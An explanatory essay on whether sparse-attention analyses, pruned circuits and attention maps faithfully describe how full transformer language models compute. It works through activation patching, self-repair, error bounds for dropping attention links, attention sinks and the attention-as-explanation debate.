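# Do sparse-attention analyses show how the full model works?

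## What is a sparse-attention analysis, and what would make it faithful?

A sparse-attention analysis is a way of studying how a language model arrives at its output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's behaviour by its internal computations. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to pass information between the words of a text. A long text can involve billions of these exchanges. To make them readable, researchers remove most of them, check that the model still produces much the same output, and present what is left as an account of how the model works. Even if the reduced model performs well, this account may be wrong about the original model, which has all of the exchanges.

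### How attention moves information

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to each token's vector, so the vector equals its starting value plus everything the earlier layers have added. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. Each layer contains a set of attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

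For every token, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query and the keys settle where the information comes from, and the values are the information itself. To update the token at position *t*, the head multiplies its query with the key of each token *s* up to and including *t*, turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one (the softmax function), and adds up the values in those proportions:

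$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{u \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_u/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, v_s$$

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. A final matrix converts the output *o* to the size of the residual stream, and the model adds the result to the stream. Each pair (*t*, *s*) in one head is an attention link, and *a* is the link's weight.

For a text of *T* tokens, every head has a table of *T* × *T* attention weights, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the size of the table. At 100,000 tokens, one head's table takes 20 gigabytes, and *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) puts the memory needed to store every table of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, at 3.84 terabytes. That total looks too low, since the factors the paper gives (34 layers, 8 heads, 20 gigabytes) multiply to 5.44 terabytes. Either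 amount is far more than an ordinary graphics card can hold.

The other motive, besides storage, is that the tables are hard to read. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer toy model with one head per layer to add two-digit numbers. Its attention was so spread out over the digits that they could not tell from the patterns how the model added.

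### Three ways of pruning

One option is to prune a trained model while it runs. A mask of zeros and ones marks which attention links to keep, and the softmax runs over only those links, so their weights increase to sum to one again. The model's parameters don't change. Rosser and colleagues' algorithm, Stream, builds a new mask for each input from the query-key scores and produces a map of how the model handled that input.

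Another method is to cut out a circuit, a subset of the model's parts said to carry out one task. The parameters again stay fixed, but the map now covers a whole family of prompts. Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small by hand, working backwards from the output (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022). Later methods automate the choice of parts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues attach an on-off switch to every neuron and channel, then use an optimiser to set the switches, penalising task errors and circuit size (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025).

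Masks and circuits keep the full model's parameters, but retraining changes them. Draye and colleagues continue training an existing model with a penalty on the number of open links, while keeping its prediction error close to the original's. Their GPT-2 ends up using 0.22% of its links on average. Gao and colleagues train models from scratch with most parameters at zero (all but about one in a thousand in the sparsest), then extract circuits from them. Both methods produce a second model, and anyone who wants to use it to learn about the full model needs an argument for why the two should work alike.

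### Ablation and activation patching

Wang and colleagues studied a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small scores the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. The usual measure is the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", which averages 3.56.

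The circuit they describe works roughly as follows. Some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. Others move that signal to the last token, where it turns attention away from "John". The last group, the Name Mover Heads, then places most of its attention on "Mary" (an average weight of 0.59) and copies that name to the output.

Claims of this kind rest on interventions. The simplest is ablation, in which researchers replace a part's output with something uninformative and see what changes. Zero is an arbitrary replacement, and later layers may depend on the part's usual output as a constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero and instead used the part's average output over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. This average keeps information about the grammar but removes the information that one name appears twice.

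Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure, which on this task goes like this:

1. Choose a clean prompt ("Mary and John… John gave a ball to") and a corrupted one that calls for a different answer ("Mary and John… Mary gave a ball to").
2. Run the model on one of them and save the output of, say, a single head.
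3. Run the model on the other prompt, overwriting that head's output with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the logit difference moves.

The direction of copying matters. Copying from the clean run into the corrupted run shows which parts are enough to bring "Mary" back, while copying the other way shows which parts are necessary for the right answer. Suppose a later part works only when it receives signals from both A and B. Restoring A alone then doesn't bring the answer back, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If either signal is enough, restoring A brings the answer back and corrupting A has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

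Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. A head that signals that a name should come next behaves the same on both prompts above, so patching misses it no matter how much the model depends on it.

### Faithful, plausible, or merely matching

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definition of faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. The paper describes an imaginary system whose explanations are plausible but not faithful. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have no connection to the model's computation. Similarly, a tidy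 attention map with one thick line from "to" back to "Mary" is very plausible, but that is no evidence that it is faithful.

Circuit researchers have used "faithfulness" differently, to mean the degree to which a circuit replicates the full model's performance (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*). By that measure, Wang and colleagues' circuit does well. Its logit difference is 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it recovers 87%. But this measure compares outputs. Drawing a conclusion about process from it requires an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found underlying much of the literature, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.

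There is little reason to assume that a sparse stand-in works the way the model does just because it matches the model's behaviour. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, notes that many sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list by different steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example in a toy model with a known mechanism, where a sparse stand-in for some of the model's parts matched its behaviour but replaced a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts.

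If a map's output differs from the model's, the map has certainly left something out, so it is still worth checking that the two match. Faithfulness is a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and task, and on which inputs. They add that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to be tested like any other, and this applies to models retrained for sparse attention.

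### Four claims that a sparse map can make

Anyone who presents a sparse map as an explanation may be asserting up to four things:

- Sufficiency: the kept links alone can produce the output.
- Reliance: the full model uses the kept links to produce the output.
- Exclusion: the full model does not use the dropped links.
- Same role: the kept parts do the same job in the full model as in the pruned one.

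An invented example shows how they differ. A model handles the Mary-and-John sentence with two heads, A and B, each with a link from the last token back to "Mary". If neither head moves the name to the last token, the model outputs "John". An analyst keeps A's link, removes B's, and sees that the pruned model outputs "Mary". At least four full models are consistent with that result.

| Full model | Output with only A's link | Output of the full model without A's link | Claims that are true |
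|---|---|---|---|
| Solo: A copies the name, B contributes nothing | Mary | John | all four |
| Twins: A and B both copy the name, and one copy is enough | Mary | Mary | sufficiency, reliance, same role |
| Backup: B copies the name; A does so only if B is missing | Mary | Mary | sufficiency |
| Relay: A's signal steers B, and B copies the name; after retraining, A copies it | Mary | John | sufficiency, reliance |

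The analyst's experiment gives the same result in every row, so it supports only sufficiency. Removing A's link from the full model helps, but it doesn't distinguish Twins from Backup or Solo from Relay. A is already active before pruning in Twins, whereas in Backup it does nothing until pruning brings it into play. Telling these two apart requires looking at what A adds to the residual stream in an undisturbed run. In Solo and Relay, A is indispensable but does a different job in each.

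Real models contain such arrangements. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Mover Heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally copy the name began to do so. This self-repair makes the ablated heads look less important than they are, and it means that a pruned model may rely on parts that the full model does not use. The compensation is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backups made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

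Even without backups, redundancy can make patching and ablation give different results. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified single-block model, that the effects of patching a part in and of ablating it are generally unrelated, and neither bounds the other. If several parts each carry enough of a signal to flip the output, patching in any one of them flips it, but ablating only one may not.

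The same head can also do different things in different contexts, so recognising it in a sparse map is not enough to tell what it does there. Earlier research found that induction heads continue repeated patterns by helping to predict "B" after "A B … A". But Wang and colleagues found that when GPT-2 small processes the Mary-and-John sentences, these heads instead supply a signal about the position of the first "John".

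Exclusion, the claim that the full model ignores the dropped links, is the claim most easily taken for granted. With a mask or a circuit, removing those links and still getting the same answer is the test that established sufficiency, so it can't also count as evidence for exclusion. Wang and colleagues devised a relevant check, which removes the same parts from the circuit and the full model and compares their performance. In Twins, the map can't output "Mary" without A, but the full model can, and this difference reveals B, which the map omits.

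Their own circuit passed this check when they removed heads at random or one class at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging sets to remove, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. A simpler circuit left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the right answer's logit. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, but random removals were enough to show that it was incomplete.

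When Gao and colleagues froze everything outside their circuits at its average, task performance held up, and when they deleted only the circuit, it collapsed. This is good evidence that the circuits are both sufficient for the task and relied on by the model, but these models were trained to have few connections. The combination is uncommon in ordinary models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

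## When does dropping weak attention links leave a head's output unchanged?

Many pruning methods choose which links to keep by their attention weights. But a head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, and a link with little weight can still supply much of that sum. Even if a head puts 95% of its weight on two tokens, dropping the rest can therefore change its output considerably. A few lines of algebra give the exact error for a single head.

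### The error for one head

Take one token's query in one head, with weights $a_s$ and values $v_s$. A mask keeps the links in a set *K* and drops those in a set *D*. Let *e* be the total weight of the dropped links, so that the kept links hold 1 − *e*. The average value in each set, weighted by attention, is

$$\bar v_K = \frac{1}{1-e}\sum_{s \in K} a_s v_s, \qquad \bar v_D = \frac{1}{e}\sum_{s \in D} a_s v_s$$

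The full output combines the two averages: $o = (1-e)\,\bar v_K + e\,\bar v_D$. With the kept weights rescaled to sum to one, the pruned head's output is simply $\bar v_K$. Subtracting gives the error:

$$o - \bar v_K = e\,(\bar v_D - \bar v_K)$$

*A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues, 2025) proves this for masks that keep the *k* largest weights. The steps above don't depend on that restriction, so the result holds for any mask.

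The error is therefore zero if the dropped links have no weight, or if their average value equals that of the kept links. In the second case, a head can lose half its attention weight and still produce the same output. Keeping the largest weights makes *e* small, but it can also increase the difference between the two averages. *ClusterAttention* (2026), which analyses the same two factors, predicts this effect where tokens' keys and values vary together.

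The error is at most *e* times the largest distance between a kept value and a dropped one, because an average can't lie outside the range of the values it averages.

Some experiments set the dropped weights to zero after the softmax and leave the other weights alone. The output then loses exactly $e\,\bar v_D$, whatever the kept values are. *SpargeAttention2* (2026) splits the error of a rescaled mask into this loss and a second term that comes from inflating the kept weights:

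$$o - \bar v_K = \sum_{s \in D} a_s v_s + \left(1 - \frac{1}{1-e}\right)\sum_{s \in K} a_s v_s$$

The two terms can cancel, as they do when all the values are equal, but they can also leave a much larger error than the dropped links would have caused by themselves.

### A worked example

Suppose a head attends to 52 tokens. One is an attention sink, a token (usually the first) that receives much of the weight but contributes little information.

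| Token | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.90 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| A | 0.05 | (10, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Fifty others | 0.001 each | (0, 10) | (0, 0.01) each, (0, 0.5) together |

The full output is (0.5, 0.5). Different masks change it as follows.

| Links kept | Weight kept | Output with rescaling | Output without rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink and A | 95% | (0.526, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
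| Sink | 90% | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| A and the fifty others | 10% | (5, 5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| A | 5% | (10, 0) | (0.5, 0) |

Keeping the sink and A retains 95% of the weight but loses half of the head's output. Keeping A alone makes the output twenty times too large in A's direction, because rescaling raises A's weight from 0.05 to 1. Dropping only the sink retains 10% of the weight, yet it reproduces the output exactly if the experimenter doesn't rescale the remaining weights.

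The bound doesn't rule out any of this. For the mask that keeps the sink and A, it allows an error of 0.05 × 14.1 = 0.71, equal to the length of the full output.

### Large values, broad averages and missing sinks

A token with a small attention weight can still contribute much of a head's output if its value is large. Token A has 5% of the weight but supplies half the output. An analyst who keeps the strongest links until they cover 90% of the weight would keep only the link to the sink and lose everything the head contributed.

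The fifty other tokens pose a different problem. Each contributes 0.01, so none looks important, but together they matter as much as A. Adding ten of them to the sink and A brings the output only to (0.521, 0.104). When a head averages over many tokens, no short list of links reproduces its output, so an accurate description has to say that it takes an average.

Tests on real models fit this pattern. *MagicPIG* (2024) kept only the highest-weighted links in tasks from RULER, a benchmark for long texts. Accuracy held up when the model had to find one or a few facts, but fell sharply when it had to find the most common words in a list. According to the paper, this is because counting tasks spread attention over more of the text. It also notes that keeping only the top links shifts even more weight onto the sink.

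Removing a sink causes the opposite kind of error. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve must still put its weight somewhere. If it puts that weight on a token with a very short value vector, it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token has much shorter keys and values than other tokens, and that it attracts attention because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) added an extra token to serve as a sink in diffusion language models, which refine a passage over several steps. In the middle layers, that token also had short values and received a large share of the attention.

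The sink's weight determines how much the other tokens contribute to the head's output. If a mask removes a sink with weight 0.90 and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, every other contribution grows tenfold.

A real sink's value is also not exactly zero. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes measurements in which the sinks' contribution to a head's output hardly varied from token to token, so it acts as a constant offset that later layers may depend on. Some researchers dispute that sinks carry little information. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites recent work arguing that the sink encodes global information that shapes the output.

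Sinks therefore make a sparse map harder to interpret. The mask usually has to include them, because dropping them changes the scale of the head's output. They then appear as the thickest lines on the map, even though they may carry almost no information. Retraining for sparse attention reduces this problem, since the sinks largely disappear in Draye and colleagues' version of GPT-2.

### Weight times value size

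In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi and colleagues proposed a better measure of a link: the length of the vector it adds, $\lVert a_s f(x_s) \rVert$. Here $f(x_s)$ is the token's value multiplied by the head's final matrix.

Without rescaling, the error is the sum of the dropped vectors, which can't be longer than their lengths added together. Dropping the links with the smallest products therefore gives the tightest bound of this kind on the error. Attention weight gives the same ranking only if all the values have similar lengths. In the example, the products are 0.5 for A, 0.01 for each of the fifty others and 0 for the sink, which fairly reflects what each token contributed.

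With rescaling, the error is $\sum_{s \in D} a_s (v_s - \bar v_K)$. What counts is then each dropped value's distance from the kept average, instead of its distance from zero. If a mask removes a single link, the full output minus the pruned one is

$$\frac{a_s}{1-a_s}\,(v_s - o)$$

For the sink in the example, this is nine times the full output with the sign reversed, although the sink's weight times its value size is zero. An analyst who ranks links by that product should either keep the sinks separately or leave the weights unscaled. The product also leaves out direction. Many small vectors pointing the same way add up, as the fifty tokens do, and two large ones pointing in opposite directions cancel.

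A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, and eviction methods save memory by discarding the entries that seem least important. *OBCache* (2025) took existing methods that score entries by attention alone and replaced those scores with estimates of how much discarding each entry would change the head's output. With LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, this consistently improved results at a given level of compression on the long-text benchmarks RULER and LongBench.

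In *Trust the Mass*, Shi and Gu (2026) searched for the best set of links to keep when the remaining weights must sum to one. The best sets they found closed only 2–5% (median) of the gap between keeping the largest weights and full attention. On their evidence, taking value vectors into account hardly improves the choice of links, and most of the error comes from dropping any links at all.

But choosing a good set of links is a different task from describing what each one does. In the example, ranking by weight rightly keeps the sink, but it also scores the sink 18 times as high as A, which contributed half the output. An explanation needs each link's contribution, so the case for using weight times value size still holds despite Shi and Gu's result.

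### How much weight is safe to drop?

*MoSAR* (Paolicelli, Martina and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that justifies masking. If the dropped links hold at most a share ε of each query's attention weight, that query's weights change by at most 2ε in total, because removing the dropped links takes away up to ε and rescaling adds the same amount to the kept ones. If no value vector is longer than *B*, each output changes by at most 2*B*ε. This lemma holds for any choice of kept links.

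How small ε must be depends on the length of the output. In the example, *B* is 10 and ε is 0.05, so the lemma allows an error of up to 1.0, but the output's length is only 0.71. To guarantee an error below 10% of that length, ε must be about 0.0035, which means dropping at most three of the fifty weak links. A head that puts most of its weight on a sink writes a short output, so it needs an especially strict threshold.

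The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since dropping a lot of attention weight still leaves the output unchanged if the dropped and kept values have the same average. It also covers a single head whose inputs are unchanged.

Can anyone know that ε is small before computing the attention? Paolicelli and colleagues show that it's possible if attention falls off reliably with distance. Let *r* be the distance between two tokens, and suppose that the exponential of every distant query-key score is at most *C* · *g*(*r*), where the sum of *g* beyond a given distance shrinks to zero as that distance grows. If the softmax denominator also never falls below some $z_0 > 0$, the weight outside a window of radius δ is at most

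$$\frac{C}{z_0}\sum_{r > \delta} g(r)$$

A wide enough window then makes the error as small as desired. Natural language doesn't follow one such rule, as the paper acknowledges, because a few distant links can be essential. Finding them generally requires the attention computation that the mask was meant to avoid. This is a serious problem for engineers who want to save computation, but it matters less to an analyst, who can run the full model on at least the shorter texts and measure the dropped weight for each head.

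Measuring the total matters because there are many weak links. The models in *MoSAR* learn to weaken distant links, multiplying them by as little as $e^{-6}$, or about 0.0025. If their scores were equal, 4,000 links weakened that much would together count as much as ten links at full strength. Paolicelli and colleagues warn about this accumulation but did not measure the dropped weight in their own models.

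### How errors pass into later layers

A pruned head adds its altered output to the residual stream, and the next layer computes its queries, keys and values from the result. Even if that layer keeps all its links, its attention weights can differ from those of the full model.

A rough bound shows how errors could build up. Suppose pruning adds an error of at most η in each layer, and a layer can stretch a difference in its input by at most a factor *L*. After *n* layers the error is at most

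$$\eta\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1})$$

With *L* = 1.2 and 12 layers, this is about 40 times the error of one layer. *Token Sample Complexity of Attention* (2025) makes this kind of argument for stacks of attention layers. The argument describes the worst case, and in practice errors may cancel or shrink. Still, an early error has more layers in which to grow, and Rosser and colleagues' Stream leaves the first layers dense.

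*Δ Attention* (Willette, Lee and Hwang, 2025) reports an experiment in which pruning attention cut accuracy from 62% to 0%. The prompt was a long list of random identifiers with matching values, and the task was to return the value for one identifier. While the model processed the prompt, each token could attend only to the first few tokens and a window of 2,048 recent ones. The model then generated its answer with full attention. Each identifier and its value fitted easily within the window, so the model should still have been able to encode the pair and look it up later.

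Willette and colleagues found that pruning shifted the layers' outputs, so later queries no longer matched the right keys. The last 128 queries ranked the earlier tokens differently than in a full run. To correct this, they computed full attention for every 64th query and added the difference between the full and pruned outputs to the neighbouring tokens as well, which raised accuracy to 44%. The correction also restores some of the missing information, so the recovery doesn't prove that the shift alone caused the failure. But it suggests that the dropped links contributed something nearly constant across neighbouring tokens, which is easy to miss in a map of individual links.

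Errors can also last beyond the pruned step. *TidalDecode* (2024) notes that tokens generated with sparse attention leave altered keys and values in the cache, where every later token can attend to them. *Sparse Attention for Visual Generation* (2026), a survey, cites a similar case in which an error in an early chunk stayed visible after later chunks returned to full attention.

This affects what we can conclude about the full model from a map. If an algorithm chooses the links for a late layer during the pruned run, it uses queries and keys that the full model never computed. It may keep a link that the full model gives almost no weight, or drop one that the full model relies on. Measuring each head's error separately, on the full model's own inputs, wouldn't reveal this mismatch.

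### Which tasks fail, and at what sparsity

*The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far of training-free sparse attention, which prunes a model's attention without retraining it. It tests six methods on nine tasks, with texts of up to 128,000 tokens, using models of 4 to 72 billion parameters from three families (Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3). Sparsity here means the share of query-key pairs that the model skips.

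| What the task requires | Example | Effect of sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from one passage | A reading question about a named document | Little loss even at 95% |
| Several separate facts | Sixteen questions about different chapters of a story | Substantial loss at 80–90% |
| The whole text, or scattered facts | Finding the ten most frequent words; following a chain of variable assignments | Loss already at 50–67% with some methods |

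Averaging over all nine tasks would hide these differences, and so would testing only on reading questions. Missing sinks probably don't explain most of the failures, because five of the six methods always keep the first tokens. One would expect word counting to be this sensitive if heads average over many tokens, but Nawrot and colleagues compared answers and did not examine individual heads.

One of the methods, FlexPrefill, keeps enough links to reach a set share of the attention weight. It did no better than a similar method with a fixed number of links, and sometimes did worse. Nawrot and colleagues think sinks are the likely reason, since a few heavily weighted tokens can meet the threshold while the method misses information spread over many weak links. This is the same failure as stopping at the sink in the worked example. The comparison doesn't cover the highest sparsities, where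 the researchers switched the threshold off.

Longer texts tolerated more pruning. At 95% sparsity, the average relative loss in performance fell from about 33% at 16,000 tokens to 26% at 32,000 and 20% at 64,000. Success at one text length is therefore weak evidence that the same sparsity level will work at another. Even at 95% sparsity, too many links remain for a person to read. With a 16,000-token prompt, each new token still draws on about 800 earlier ones in every head.

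The failures don't show that the tasks need dense attention, because performance depends on which links the mask keeps as well as how many. While the model reads the prompt, choosing the same important tokens for all queries works well for finding specific facts, but choosing separate blocks of text for each group of queries works better for tasks with several steps. All six methods also estimate importance from attention scores, and Nawrot and colleagues say it is unknown how much a mask that retains the most attention differs from one chosen to preserve task performance.

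## Do sparse attention weights show which input words mattered?

Even if a mask keeps the right links in every head, an analyst still has to work out which words those links involve. This is simple in the first layer, where each token's vector represents only that token and its position. In later layers, the vector at position 12, for example, also contains information that earlier layers moved there from other positions. A link to position 12 then leads to a mixture of words, and word 12 may be only a small part of it.

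### Attention between mixtures

Suppose a model classifies the review "The film was not good." A first-layer head adds information about "not" to the vector for "good". A head in a later layer then copies information from that vector to the vector for the full stop, which the model uses to make its prediction. A map of the later layer shows one thick link to "good", even though "not" determined the prediction. An analyst can trace the prediction to "not" by following the links back through the layers, but only if the mask kept the first-layer link between "good" and "not".

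Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT, a 2018 language model whose tokens attend to words on both sides. They used gradients, which measure how much one quantity changes when another changes slightly, to estimate how much each input word contributed to each internal vector. A word's contribution to the vector at its own position fell from layer to layer but usually remained the largest single contribution. Most of the rest came from nearby words. They could also usually identify a vector's original word, though less reliably in later layers. Labelling positions by their words is therefore a reasonable shorthand, but it hides the other words in the mixture.

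Ranking links by weight times value size, as the previous section suggests, doesn't solve this, because the value vector comes from the same mixture.

The weights have another weakness as evidence. Brunner and colleagues prove that if a text has more than *d* + 1 tokens, where *d* is the length of a head's value vectors, many different sets of weights give exactly the same output. With that many tokens, there are always changes $\delta_s$, not all zero, that satisfy

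$$\sum_s \delta_s v_s = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_s \delta_s = 0$$

Softmax weights are all positive, so they stay positive if we add a small enough multiple of any of these changes. They also still sum to one, and the head's output stays the same. In GPT-2 small, where *d* is 64, the last token's weights in a 1,000-token text can change in at least 1,000 − 64 − 1 = 935 independent directions without changing the head's output.

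Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. When they did this in BERT, a large peak of attention on the separator token in the middle layers disappeared. The correlation between the original and corrected weights also fell as texts grew longer. But a model still computes one particular set of weights from its queries and keys, and those weights aren't necessarily arbitrary just because others would have worked. Researchers had already argued over this point.

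### The attention-as-explanation dispute

In the late 2010s, many text classifiers had only one attention layer. An encoder first produced a vector for each word. The encoder was often a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads the text one word at a time in each direction and keeps a running summary. The attention layer took a weighted average of the vectors, and a final layer turned that average into a prediction. Researchers often displayed the attention weights as a heat map over the words and treated the words with the highest weights as the reasons for the prediction.

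Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that a faithful heat map should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared attention with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the prediction changes when a word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. On IMDb film reviews, τ between attention and gradients was 0.37 with an LSTM encoder and about 0.65 with a simple encoder that processed each word separately. On newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, it was 0.08–0.13 with the LSTM and again about 0.65 with the simple encoder. Jain and Wallace suspected that agreement was lower with the LSTM because it mixes words, so every word can influence every vector.

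They also argued that different weights should lead to different predictions. Holding the rest of the model fixed, they shuffled the weights at random, which often barely changed the output. Then they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. For one negative review, the original heat map highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. There were exceptions, such as hospital records in which a few telltale words indicated diabetes. Moving attention away from those words did change the prediction.

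Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied a lower standard by asking only whether attention ranks the encoder's vectors correctly, regardless of which words those vectors carry information about. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the classifier changed its decision. In models that assigned attention weights to whole sentences, setting the largest weight to zero left the decision unchanged in at least 84% of texts on each of four datasets. This is probably partly because several sentences may each reveal the topic.

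But attention was also a poor guide to which sets of vectors mattered. Removing vectors in order of their gradients often changed the decision after fewer removals than removing them in order of attention. In every model with an encoder, this happened on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. Serrano and Smith then varied how far the encoder mixed the words. When each vector drew only on its neighbours, decisions changed after fewer removals than with a recurrent encoder. Without an encoder, they changed after even fewer, and attention was about as good a guide as gradients or better. This is the best evidence from the dispute that mixing, more than attention itself, made the heat maps misleading.

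Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepting the correlation results but objecting to the altered weights. A model learns its attention together with its other parts, so weights that an optimiser picks separately for each text may not belong to any model that training could produce. They also argued that attention can be one explanation among several. On two news datasets, they found that equal weights worked almost as well as learned ones, so changing the weights there could show little.

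For a fairer comparison, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to reproduce the original model's predictions with different attention weights. On IMDb, one such model matched the original's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, although its attention diverged from the original's by 0.615, where the maximum is about 0.69. They then used each model's weights to guide a simpler classifier that processed each word separately. It scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative model's weights. The original weights therefore contained information about which words were useful, even though the full model performed just as well with very different weights.

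Jain and Wallace wanted attention weights to identify the words responsible for a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that a rationale doesn't have to be unique if it only needs to be plausible, but conceded that their own alternative models should worry anyone looking for a single faithful account. A sparse map offered as an account of how a model works has to be faithful, which is a more demanding standard than plausibility. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites work arguing that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends heavily on the task, which fits the diabetes result.

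### Does sparsity help?

Jain and Wallace hoped that sparse attention would do better, since a model that reads only a few inputs must base its prediction on those. *Order in the Court* (2021) describes sparsity as one of several remedies researchers proposed in response to Jain and Wallace's critique. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021), Meister, Lazov and colleagues tested this idea on three two-way classification tasks: the sentiment of IMDb reviews, the sentiment of single sentences from film reviews (SST), and the topic of newsgroup posts (20News). They used a bidirectional LSTM and a small transformer with two layers and one head.

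To make attention sparse, they replaced softmax with sparsemax, which picks the set of weights closest to the raw scores **z**:

$$\text{sparsemax}(\mathbf z) = \arg\min_{\mathbf p}\ \lVert \mathbf p - \mathbf z\rVert^2, \qquad p_i \ge 0,\ \ \sum_i p_i = 1$$

For scores of 1, 0.5 and −1, softmax gives weights of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, while sparsemax gives 0.75, 0.25 and exactly 0. A variant called sparsegen adds a setting, λ, that controls how sparse the weights are.

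Sparse attention selects among the encoder's output vectors, so Meister and colleagues checked whether each vector depended mainly on one input word. They used gradients to measure each word's influence on each vector, then calculated how evenly that influence was spread. The normalised entropy they used is 0 if one word has all the influence and 1 if all words have the same amount. The averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.93, far from the 0 that a one-to-one match between vectors and words would give, and sparsemax hardly changed them.

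They then measured how well attention agreed with the importance of the words and of the internal vectors. The table gives the average Kendall's τ between attention and gradient-based importance.

| Model and task | Input words, softmax → sparsemax | Internal vectors, softmax → sparsemax |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, IMDb | 0.36 → 0.31 | 0.77 → 0.98 |
| LSTM, 20News | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.78 → 0.98 |
| LSTM, SST | 0.25 → 0.45 | 0.80 → 0.97 |
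| Transformer, IMDb | 0.67 → 0.44 | 0.76 → 0.92 |
| Transformer, 20News | 0.54 → 0.47 | 0.62 → 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.89 → 0.88 |

Sparse attention weights agreed closely with the importance of the internal vectors. Part of this agreement is built in, because a vector with zero weight can't affect the average and so scores zero on both measures. Agreement was always lower for the input words, and in four of the six cases sparsity reduced it further. When Meister and colleagues gradually increased λ on IMDb, the correlation between attention and word importance declined. They concluded that sparsity may make attention less usable as an explanation, possibly because the model then spreads information across more internal vectors.

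The evidence that sparsity does harm is weaker than the evidence that it fails to help. With leave-one-out scores instead of gradients, agreement with the input words fell in three cases and rose in three. The spread of influence within the internal vectors fell slightly in five of six cases, though one would expect it to rise if sparsity encouraged mixing. The paper also reports that the importance of the input words became more evenly spread as sparsity increased, but the correlations with λ are negative, which implies the reverse because the paper defines λ so that a larger value means more sparsity. Meister and colleagues also cite a contrary result by Treviso and Martins, who found that sparsity made attention more useful for explaining decisions.

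The correlation also depends on how importance is measured. In the sparse transformer on IMDb, attention had a correlation of 0.92 with the gradient-based importance of the internal vectors but only 0.19 with their leave-one-out importance. Neither measure is a ground truth, so a low correlation can't prove that attention is wrong.

### From small classifiers to current language models

These experiments used classifiers with at most a few layers. Current language models have more layers, which give words more opportunities to mix, but they also differ in two ways that limit mixing. Their residual stream retains each token's starting vector, and most of them, unlike BERT, don't let tokens attend to later ones, so the vector at position 12 never contains information from word 13.

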